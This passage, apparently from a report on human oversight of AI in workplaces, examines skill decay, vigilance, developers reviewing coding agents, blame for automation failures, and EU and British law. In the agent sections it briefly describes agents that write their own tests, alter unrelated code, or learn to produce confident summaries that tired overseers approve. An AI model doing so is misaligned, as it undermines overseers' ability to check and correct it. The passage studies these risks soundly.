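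The other route is a collective agreement between a union and employers. The Writers Guild of America secured terms on AI in its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, after a strike of almost five months. A studio cannot require writers to use AI software, and it must tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. It also cannot use AI-generated material to undermine their credit. A writer who reworks an AI draft is doing something close to an overseer's job, and these terms protect her in ways that a better interface could not, though they are not evidence that the finished scripts are any better.

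British call-centre workers have less bargaining power. Researchers writing in Social Europe note that unions in Britain have a weaker voice than in many EU countries. They recommend workplace committees of workers and their representatives to monitor how employers introduce AI, along with rights to information, consultation and negotiation. Such committees could decide who reviews a disputed score, how quickly, and whether the worker loses pay in the meantime.

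Bargaining does not solve every problem with workshops. Unions and works councils speak for employees, so patients and unemployed people still need another way to be heard. Employees may also have an interest in hiding their mistakes. To learn whether tutors catch wrong marks, an exams office has to record which ones they miss, and doing so also monitors their performance. A works council could reasonably object if the office planned to discipline tutors over the results. An agreement to report only team totals, and to use them to improve the job rather than rank tutors, would protect staff and still show how many errors got through.

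## Skill, attention and workload over time

An agreement between a works council and an employer defines an oversight role at the start. Two years later, a tutor who once caught seven wrong marks in ten might catch four, even though her screen, targets and pay are the same. She may have graded so little that she no longer trusts her own judgment, or read so many correct marks that she has stopped reading carefully. The AI may also produce more than she has time to check. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

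### Losing the skill to judge

The tutor learned to recognize good answers by grading. Once an AI does the grading, she gets less practice, which was one of Bainbridge's concerns about process operators in 1983.

The most detailed account of this in workplaces using AI comes from cancer treatment. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a system they call RadPlan through its first year of routine use at five hospital sites in North America. RadPlan drafts radiation plans, which must give a tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it, and staff review and adjust the drafts. The 42 participants were doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

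RadPlan was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. A senior doctor said "My intuition is rusting" and explained that he less often sensed that something in a complex plan was wrong. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

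These are self-reports, and people can overestimate or underestimate their skills. During a workshop, the researchers also asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the AI. They took longer than they used to, but the researchers report no timings from before RadPlan, so the comparison seems to rest on memory. The study also includes no count of the faulty plans that staff let through. It is good evidence that experienced people felt their judgment fading while every official number improved, but much weaker evidence of how much it had faded.

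Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance for other procedures. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains why other researchers dispute that this shows a loss of skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and only nineteen doctors took part. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both probably would have if the doctors had become less skilled.

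Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which novice software engineers worked faster with AI but developed less skill. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, report that the participants who delegated their coding tasks learned the least, while those who stayed mentally engaged did better, though still worse than people without AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes more encouraging studies of programmers and students, in which some ways of working with AI preserved learning. For oversight, this gap in skill matters most when the experienced tutors leave and their successors have never graded an exam alone.

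### Why a sensible employer might let skill fade

Caosun and Aral built a mathematical model of the trade-off between output now and skill later. Let S be a worker's skill, M the most she could reach, and u the share of her work for which she uses AI, from 0 to 1. Her skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(M − S) − κuS

The first term is what she learns from working unaided, the second is what she forgets by relying on AI, and κ sets the speed of both. Skill stops changing when S = (1 − u)M, so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

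Suppose a tutor starts at full skill and uses AI for 80% of her grading. With κ at 0.3 per year, a value Caosun and Aral use for illustration, her skill would fall to about 79% of its potential after one year and 38% after five, and would eventually level off near 20%. If she then went back to unaided grading, she would need about 2.3 years to regain half the skill she had lost.

Her output at any moment is

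(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where α is what the AI adds whoever uses it, β is how far its value depends on her skill, and γ reflects the fact that people delegate the easiest tasks first. Depending on α and β, the best policy is to avoid AI, to use it for part of the work or to automate everything, and the last two can each leave the worker better or worse off in the long run. That makes five cases in all. In the bad ones, a manager who foresees the loss of skill may still choose AI, because the gains come early and the losses late.

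The "trap" in the title arises when the person who decides how much AI to use does not bear the resulting loss of skill. In one example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. At the manager's level, the worker's skill settles at about 75% of her potential instead of 86%. If the manager is impatient enough, the worker can end up worse off over her career than she would have been without AI.

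These results come from a model rather than data. Caosun and Aral assume a single kind of skill, fixed values of α and β, and AI use that always reduces skill on balance. They acknowledge that this excludes AI that teaches people something, and new skills such as evaluating AI output. The model also links skill to practice too strictly to be plausible. A dosimetrist who makes one plan in twenty by hand would end up with 5% of her potential skill, which few people who have kept up a skill with occasional practice would believe.

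The model's most important assumption for oversight is that checking does not count as practice. In its skill equation, an hour of careful review has the same effect as an hour of rubber-stamping. Caosun and Aral recommend workflows in which people evaluate and reshape the AI's output, but in the model these workflows only make skill more valuable, which can change how much AI the manager chooses. Whether checking maintains skill probably depends on how people do it. A tutor who decides on her own mark before looking at the AI's is still grading, so she gets more practice than one who reads the AI's mark and looks for a reason to object. The workshop participants who regraded everything were slow, but they would have stayed good at grading.

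### Learning from the system, or about it

An overseer needs to learn how the AI behaves, but as she learns, her own judgment may shift toward the AI's output. One RadPlan physicist said the AI's suggestions had all begun to look "right" to him, even when they weren't perfect. Another sometimes doubted himself when he disagreed with the AI.

An overseer who absorbs the system's way of judging applicants may catch fewer of its errors even if her general skill is intact. If the hiring manager who caught 35 of 50 wrong recommendations now shares the system's mistake in 20 of those cases, she can catch errors only among the other 30. At the same 70% rate, she catches 21. She also agrees with the system more often, which her employer might take as a sign that the system has improved.

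Some of the hospital's staff found their own ways to maintain their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which the team guessed RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet probably helps people learn what RadPlan tends to do, which is useful, but it rewards agreeing with RadPlan even though another plan may be better. A safer version would have each person write their own plan first and then guess how RadPlan's would differ.

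Colleagues are another source of learning. Ehsan and colleagues added a display to RadPlan that recorded who had changed a plan, what they had done, when and why. Clinicians said that seeing colleagues override the AI helped them avoid following it blindly. The display did go into daily use, although the evidence that it helps is again clinicians' own accounts. It could also lead everyone to copy the most confident colleague. The clinicians thought their habit of challenging one another was enough to prevent this, but that may not hold in a department where colleagues challenge each other less.

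### Two kinds of boredom

People detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour.

Psychologists agree that this decline happens when signals are rare and faint, but they dispute why. Watching may be hard work that uses up a limited capacity, or it may demand so little that the mind wanders. They also dispute how much of the decline is a loss of sensitivity and how much is a stricter threshold. Someone who hardly ever sees a signal may stop expecting one and raise her threshold, as the hiring manager did when her boss complained. A break might restore a tired person's sensitivity, but it would not make her expect more errors.

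Overseeing AI can be boring either because events are rare or because the reviewing is repetitive. A person who supervises self-driving vehicles may wait all day for something to happen. A tutor with four hundred scripts is always busy, but she makes the same kind of judgment again and again and nearly always finds that the mark is right. The statistics tutors called their reading boring in this second sense. An extra task might keep the vehicle supervisor alert but would only add to the tutor's workload.

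*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep granting an AI agent permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a plausible effect of repeated review, but the work is a position paper and presents no new measurements of how detection changes over an hour or a working day.

The RadPlan study suggests that more than tiredness is involved. Staff relaxed on routine cases and became more careful when a case was complex or rare. One senior doctor ignored the AI's plan when a patient had unusual anatomy. So these clinicians could still concentrate, and chose when to do so. This works well only if errors occur where people expect them, so it fails when a plan wrongly looks routine. Less experienced staff also sometimes felt secure even with complex cases.

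### What developers do when they oversee agents

Software developers have some of the longest experience of overseeing AI agents, which can plan a change, edit files and run the code themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of such agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

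The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it, and cut large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because the pieces were small enough to finish quickly. They reviewed the result afterwards and talked about this step the most.

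Reviewing the agent's code was harder than it looked. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out code he had not written just to change a font size. After asking the agent to fix a fault, developers had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts. Some still read every line when the code had to fit into a larger system, but developers also used four shortcuts to save time, each of which can miss particular errors.

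| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | Nobody tested for the fault, especially if the agent wrote the tests |
| Skim the code or the agent's summary | A small error in a long change, or something left out |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | Almost anything, because the developer cannot judge the work |

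One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to him, but he lacked the knowledge to assess them, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms his epistemic access was poor. Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

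Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything an agent produces, but necessary shortcuts can still let errors through, and we cannot tell from the interviews how many did. The interviews also describe heavy users at well-resourced firms who mostly delegated small tasks. Longer tasks would probably make both watching and reviewing harder.

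### Less effort, or effort postponed?

Agents looked much less burdensome in an experiment with students who had never used one. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) had 20 students solve programming problems with two tools for 40 minutes each. One was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to the programmer and which the students already used regularly. The other was OpenHands, an agent that writes and runs code by itself. With OpenHands, task correctness was 35% higher on average than with Copilot, and the students spent about half as much of their own time and reported significantly less mental load.

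This counts against the idea that agents always overload people. Much of the saving came from work the agent did alone, such as finding bugs and setting up the software the tasks required. But three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The students also had trouble understanding what the agent produced, and they did not have to maintain the code afterwards. The interviewed developers described what happens when somebody has to change or explain such code. An agent can therefore halve the effort of finishing a task and still leave more work for whoever is responsible for it later.

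People may not notice this extra work. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a large behavioural study in which tasks could feel shorter with AI because they took less effort. In a 2025 trial summarised in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing that it made them at least 20% faster. The tools have changed since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared, but the gap between felt and measured time is a reason for employers to time the checking rather than ask staff how long it takes. Time is only part of the burden, and neither result measures how tired people are after a day of reviewing.

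### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more steps than people can follow, so people approve them by habit, and continued use of AI weakens the skills they would need to catch an error. If the developer then treats their approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve.

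The claim about training is a warning about what could happen, which the paper describes as a potential feedback loop. The claim about skill relies mostly on studies of people who use AI to do their work, rather than people who check the AI's work. Someone who works out her own answer before looking at the AI's might keep her skill for years. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people who rely on an AI for a task and check it only lightly may get worse at that task. Samir Passi co-wrote the hospital study, the developer interviews and this paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

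Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. The interviewed developers had adapted within months. They had learned some habits that probably help oversight, such as keeping tasks small, and others that probably harm it, such as trusting a plan they had not compared with the code.

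### Remedies and where they come from

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies but test none of them. Several are older than AI.

| Remedy | Main purpose | Use with AI | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Keeping skill | A few RadPlan staff, on their own initiative | Pilots who fly by hand between assisted flights |
| Rotation | Relieving tedium | A proposal by Mitchell and colleagues | Job rotation in industry |
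| Sampling | Reducing workload | The statistics tutors read a share of conversations | Factory quality inspection |
| Grouped review | Reducing interruptions | Developers review finished pieces of work | Code review between colleagues |
| Limit on agents per person | Reducing workload | Not tested in the agent studies | Limits on how many robots one person controls |

Even where people have used a remedy with AI, these studies did not measure whether it kept overseers catching errors.

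Unaided practice has the strongest reasoning behind it, and it may take little time. When a RadPlan physicist argued for manual practice time, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But suppose a dosimetrist makes 20 plans a week that each used to take an hour, and RadPlan saves her 15% of that time, or three hours. Making one plan by hand would use nine minutes of those three hours, or a little over an hour if she is so out of practice that it takes twice as long as it used to. The practice should include awkward cases, and she should get feedback on her work. For beginners, Caosun and Aral recommend learning the whole job before getting the AI, which makes sense even if one doubts their equations.

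Whenever one RadPlan doctor approved three plans in a row without real scrutiny, he took it as a warning sign and reviewed a case with the AI off for practice. An employer could adopt the same rule, but it would sometimes interrupt people who were working sensibly, because quick approvals are often right when the cases are easy.

The benefit of **rotation** depends on the other task. Moving a tutor from one AI grader to another gives her some variety but no practice in grading. If she spends every second week grading without AI, she gets both. Frequent rotation has a drawback in jobs where the overseer must remember a lot, because a developer new to a project cannot easily tell whether an agent's change will break something elsewhere.

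**Sampling** gives the overseer time to read each output properly but leaves most outputs unread. It suits exam marks, which the university can correct later, much better than an agent that might delete a database. Errors are also still rare in the sample. If one mark in 200 is wrong, a tutor who carefully checks 40 will usually find no errors. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest planting known errors, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. Eight planted errors among the 40 would give the tutor something to find and show how many she misses. But she might catch a larger share of errors than usual simply because there are far more of them. Someone must also remove the false marks before students see them.

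In **grouped review**, the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and then presents all the changes together. The developer gets fewer permission requests and can see how the changes fit together. She may approve the whole group without reading it, although in Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who could accept everything at once accepted everything about as often as those who decided item by item. The groups have to stay small enough to read. Irreversible actions should still need permission beforehand, because a review afterwards comes too late.

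**A limit on agents per person** can start from simple arithmetic. Researchers who study teams of robots call the number that one person can handle "fan-out", and estimate it as

1 + (minutes an agent works alone ÷ minutes of attention it then needs)

If an agent works for 30 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to review, one developer can oversee four agents. If each result needs two five-minute corrections and she reviews everything again after each one, the agent works for 40 minutes and she spends 30 minutes reviewing, so she can oversee only two. Even two is too many in practice, because it leaves her only 10 minutes in every 70 for breaks and for remembering what each agent was doing.

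A developer can oversee fewer agents when each one works faster. If an agent does the same job in 10 minutes instead of 30, and the job still needs 10 minutes of review, she can oversee two agents instead of four. A fixed limit on agents per person therefore becomes too high whenever the agents speed up. Limiting unreviewed work would be more robust, for example by having every agent pause once three changes are waiting for her review.

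## Authority, responsibility and blame

If one of those agents deletes a customer database, the developer's employer may want to know why she let it. She was allowed to stop the agent, and it was her job to review its work. That doesn't mean she could have noticed the problem in time, or that she should pay for the damage.

A role can give someone a formal right to intervene, the practical ability to do so, responsibility for the task, and liability for the outcome. The right comes from rules. The ability depends on what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, and on having enough time. Responsibility for the task means others expect the person to do it and explain how they did it. Liability means the person may be punished or have to pay if things go wrong.

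All four mattered in a fatal accident that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with her bicycle.

| What a role can give | The question to ask | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| Formal right | Do the rules let her intervene? | Yes, she was there to take over |
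| Practical ability | Could she notice the problem and act in time? | Partly: she could brake, but only if she was still watching the road |
| Responsibility for the task | Whose job is it? | Hers: she had to monitor the car |
| Liability for the outcome | Who faces punishment or pays? | She faced criminal charges and Uber did not |

The driver bore some responsibility, since video showed her glancing down into her lap just before the crash. But she had no control over Uber's software, which failed to recognise the pedestrian and disabled the safety features Volvo had built into the car. Those features would probably have stopped the car in time. Even so, the local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

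Other jobs combine the four differently. An exam tutor with 15 seconds for each answer may have the right to change any mark but not much ability to do so. A technician could be able to halt a hiring system with one command but have no right to do it without a director's permission.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's term covers more than scapegoating, because the way an organisation divides control and responsibility can produce this result without anyone planning it.

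Her clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. It hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

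The rules for certifying autopilots made this outcome likely. Under the American rules that Elish examines, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Something similar could happen with the hiring software. If the vendor promises only to display a warning about poor audio, and the manager overlooks it among 200 files, the software has still worked as promised.

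The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 followed a similar course. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water in it. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the substitute they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

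Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain. The story also became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

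Elish drew on a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so her work shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. She also wrote about public perceptions rather than legal liability. The Air France case is also a difficult example, because she accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover. She argues that poor design and years spent mostly monitoring left them badly prepared to use it, which spreads the blame more widely but still leaves some with the pilots.

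Laux gave a clearer example on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. After two Boeing crashes, people first blamed the pilots, but it later emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down. Laux also noted that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. A nominal overseer can therefore benefit an employer by making the system look trustworthy before a failure and taking the blame afterwards.

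### Who felt responsible for the drone crash

Elish wrote about how outsiders assign blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked overseers about their own responsibility. The paper reports further questions from the drone experiment, in which a simulated AI gave people one, two, four or six actions to choose from. The tenth and last flight crashed whatever they chose. The 274 participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash. They also rated whether they had caused it and whether they could have prevented, foreseen or understood it.

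The table shows how strongly the number of actions affected each rating. H is the statistic from a test that compares the groups' ranked answers. Dividing H by 273, the number of participants minus one, gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with the number of actions.

| Rating | H | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% |
| Having caused it or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% |
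| Having been able to foresee and understand it | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |
| The developer's responsibility | No significant difference | |

People who could select only one action felt much less responsible than those who had two, four or six to choose from. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the latter three groups. Ratings of the system differed slightly between the groups with one and six actions, although the paper's abstract describes them as unchanged.

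Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, provided some meaningful choice remains. But on the last flight nobody had a meaningful choice, because no action could save the drone. The overseers had no way of knowing this, and those with six actions felt more responsible for losing the drone than those with one. In this case the feeling of responsibility depended on having several actions to choose from, whether or not any of them worked.

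This could make a moral crumple zone hard for the overseer to recognise, because she may sincerely accept blame for something she could not have prevented. It could also tempt employers to offer overseers pseudo-choices. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might do this, and their results suggest that two buttons may be enough to make a person feel responsible. They argue that oversight based on such choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy the law.

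The participants were mostly laypeople who faced no real consequences, and a single question measured each party's responsibility. Faas and colleagues interpret the AI's ratings as a sign that people treated it as a moral agent. That may be an overinterpretation, since people also say ice was responsible for an accident without thinking that ice has duties.

### Blame without control, and support as an excuse

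An employer can wrongly blame an overseer for an error she had no real chance of catching, or wrongly let her use the AI as an excuse for one she could easily have caught. In the second case, a hiring manager might have the garbled transcript open and a minute to listen to the recording, but reject the applicant without listening and later justify the decision by citing the AI's score of 38.

The drone study is better evidence about the first mistake than the second. People with one selectable action could only take it or reject everything, and rejecting everything did not save the drone either. They were right to feel they had little influence, so their low ratings were not an excuse. To study excuses, researchers would need to let the AI recommend a bad action while a good one was still available, then see whether people who followed the AI felt less responsible. They would also need to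 test whether people who feel less responsible check less carefully. The drone study cannot show this, because the group that felt least responsible had no wrong action to choose in the rounds that counted.

Safety investigators use the substitution test to tell the two cases apart. They ask whether a comparable person with the same training, information and time would probably have done the same. Suppose a tutor with 15 seconds per answer misses a wrong mark, and the exams office gives the same batch to ten other tutors under the same conditions. If nine miss it too, the office should change the conditions, but if nine catch it, the office should ask the first tutor to explain the miss.

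The test is fairer to overseers than asking whether the error looks obvious in hindsight, because almost any error does. But it would excuse the carelessness that reliable systems produce in nearly everyone. It may be right not to punish individuals for this, but the employer is then responsible for a job that makes nearly everyone careless.

Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly what they are and are not responsible for. In their experiment, performance improved only when people had no choice left, and the researchers ask whether the law should require a human at all in such a case. That requirement is hard to justify if the AI never errs, but if it does err, the person needs at least one option that the AI has not approved.

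### The AI Act as a job description

The EU's AI Act sets part of the overseer's role in law. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those with uses listed in Annex III. The listed employment uses are recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance. These cover the hiring system and would also cover software that scores an agent's calls. The exam grader is listed under education.

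Article 14 covers what the system must let an overseer do and is addressed mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the employer. The two articles can be read together as a description of the hiring manager's job, as follows.

| Part of the job | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
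|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | She can understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output (Article 14) | How well she must understand it |
| Resisting automation bias | She can remain aware of the tendency (Article 14) | Whether her workload makes it worse |
| Intervening | She can override or ignore an output and stop the system (Article 14), and has the authority to do so (Article 26) | What using that authority costs her |
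| Competence and training | She has what is "necessary" (Article 26) | How much that is |
| Support | She has what is "necessary" (Article 26) | Whether it includes time, colleagues or breaks |

These duties fall on companies, not on the overseer, so an employer cannot pass its legal duty to the manager by naming her on a form. Under Article 26, if the employer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A manager who documents that the system marks down non-native speakers may give her employer such a reason. The employer must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and these might later help to show what she could have known.

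Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. This gives a call-centre agent a right to know that software scores her, but it does not give her a veto or, by itself, a say in how the scoring works.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of it, but the bias occurs at the employer's workplace, where workload and routine can make it worse. The vendor of the hiring software could display a good warning about over-reliance and still have no influence over a manager's daily target of 200 files. The employer's duties under Article 26 do not mention the bias.

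Neither article expressly protects an overseer from her employer if she uses her authority. EU whistleblowing rules cover people who report breaches of the Act, but a manager who halts the scoring for an afternoon is doing her job and may have no breach to report. If her boss then gives her a poor appraisal for the delay, she will probably hesitate next time. An employer could prevent this by promising in the job description not to penalise interventions made in good faith, even mistaken ones.

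These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for some existing systems, so an employer should check whether it covers a hiring tool bought before the deadline.

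### Couriers and the right to a human review

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Much of it concerns whether they are employees, but it also regulates how platforms use algorithms to manage them. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the directive bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them, which is more than Article 26 of the AI Act requires.

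Workers can have a person review significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. But a courier whose account the app suspends after a customer complaint may get a reply from a person without a real review if that person sees only the app's risk score or lacks the authority to restore the account.

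The directive also forbids platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A platform in the EU would therefore have trouble justifying the kind of sentiment analysis that British call centres use on their staff.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met it. According to Human Rights Watch, eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft by late November. The Commission can take late states to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a different directive.

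The delay matters because a worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her country has turned it into law. In practice, national laws will determine who at a platform may override an automated decision and how far that person is protected from retaliation, and most states have not yet passed those laws.

The directive does not help tutors, recruiters or call-centre agents, who do not work through platforms. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general, but the request does not bind employers.

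### The British approach

Britain has no law specifically about AI. Researchers writing in Social Europe explain that each sector's regulator instead applies general principles. British data protection law does give people rights, including the right to human intervention, when a significant decision about them is fully automated. But these rights belong to the person affected and, unlike Articles 14 and 26, do not describe in general what an overseer must know and be able to do.

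In a British call centre, the manager's power to correct a score therefore depends largely on the employer, so some agents can get a review and others find it difficult. The researchers recommend a legal requirement for human oversight, along with manager training and openness about the scoring criteria. French and German managers will not benefit from the AI Act's oversight duties until December 2027 either, which narrows the contrast with the EU for now.

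### What these laws leave to the employer

Formal authority to override an algorithm can achieve little in practice, as Polish job centres showed between 2014 and 2019. The centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often left advisers unable to intervene effectively.

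Article 26 would address the training directly, and perhaps some of the rest through the word "support". But it sets no limit on workload and no minimum time per case, and it expressly preserves the employer's freedom to organise its resources and activities. Suppose a manager oversees 40 call-centre agents who each take 30 calls a day, and they contest 2% of the 1,200 resulting scores. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she needs four hours a day for the 24 reviews. If her employer gives her one hour, she has two and a half minutes for each. If she is competent, well trained and fully authorised, whether this breaks the law depends on how a court or regulator interprets "necessary support".

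These provisions address job quality even less clearly. A tutor could have every power that Article 14 lists and still spend all day checking marks alone, never learning whether her corrections were right. If the work-design argument is correct, she will become less attentive and less willing to intervene. Her employer's paperwork would still be in order, and an auditor checking for a stop button and a training certificate would not detect the decline.

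The Act also sets no standard of error. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. They add that it will often be hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision, because nobody can be certain what the unbiased decision would have been. The lack of a standard affects blame as well as compliance. If the university has never decided whether the answer about the even numbers deserves a point, it cannot fairly discipline a tutor for letting the AI withhold the point.

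Technical standards could settle some of this. Laux and Ruschemeier want the official standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and employers accountable. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux said that the International Organization for Standardization was also writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. In the meantime, employers who appoint overseers have to decide for themselves how much time to allow per case, how much work to assign and what counts as an error.

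## Writing an oversight role and testing whether it works

An employer can make those decisions before anyone starts the job by writing them into a role specification. The following example uses an invented company and invented figures.

A logistics company gets 500 job applications a week. An AI system scores each one against the criteria for the job and puts the top 100 on a shortlist. Hiring managers read the shortlisted applications and choose whom to interview. The other 400 applicants are rejected a week later. An experienced recruiter oversees the ranking for five hours a week and does ordinary recruiting the rest of the time. Before using the system, the company would have to establish whether Article 22 of the GDPR allows it to reject people whose applications nobody has read.

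| Entry | Weak wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to prevent | Ensure that we use AI responsibly. | Prevent the rejection of suitable applicants, especially because of a CV's layout, a career break or a foreign qualification. |
| Standard of error | The ranking must be accurate and fair. | A rejection is an error if two recruiters, reading separately and without the score, would both interview the applicant under the criteria for the post. The head of recruitment owns this standard and settles disputes. |
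| Cases to review | Review a selection of applications. | Review 60 a week, which the software picks and mixes: 36 random rejections, 8 rejections with a known risk, 12 shortlisted applications and 4 test cases. |
| What you see | You have access to all relevant information. | Read the application and the criteria, and record a verdict. Then open the score, the AI's reasons and the text it extracted from the CV, and record a final verdict. |
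| Interventions | Raise concerns where appropriate. | Add any applicant to the shortlist, or hold all rejections for a post for up to five working days. You need nobody's approval. |
| Time and volume | Take sufficient time. | You have five hours a week, in sessions of at most an hour. If that is too little, review fewer applications and report how many. |
| Training and practice | Complete the annual course on AI bias. | Before you start, judge 50 past applications, including many the AI got wrong, and go through your mistakes with a colleague. Once a month, draw up a shortlist without the AI. |
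| Peer discussion | Share experiences with colleagues. | Every two weeks, discuss five difficult applications with two other recruiters, after all three of you have judged them alone. |
| Feedback | You will receive regular feedback. | Each month you get the test cases you missed, a second reader's verdict on everyone you added, and a list of what changed because of your reports. |
| Escalation | Report serious problems to management. | Report two confirmed errors with the same cause to the head of recruitment that day. She decides within two working days whether to stop using the ranking for those posts, and records why. |
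| Protection | Speak up without fear. | Additions and holds made in good faith never count against you, even if they prove wrong. Your bonus does not depend on how fast we fill posts. |

### Why the wording matters

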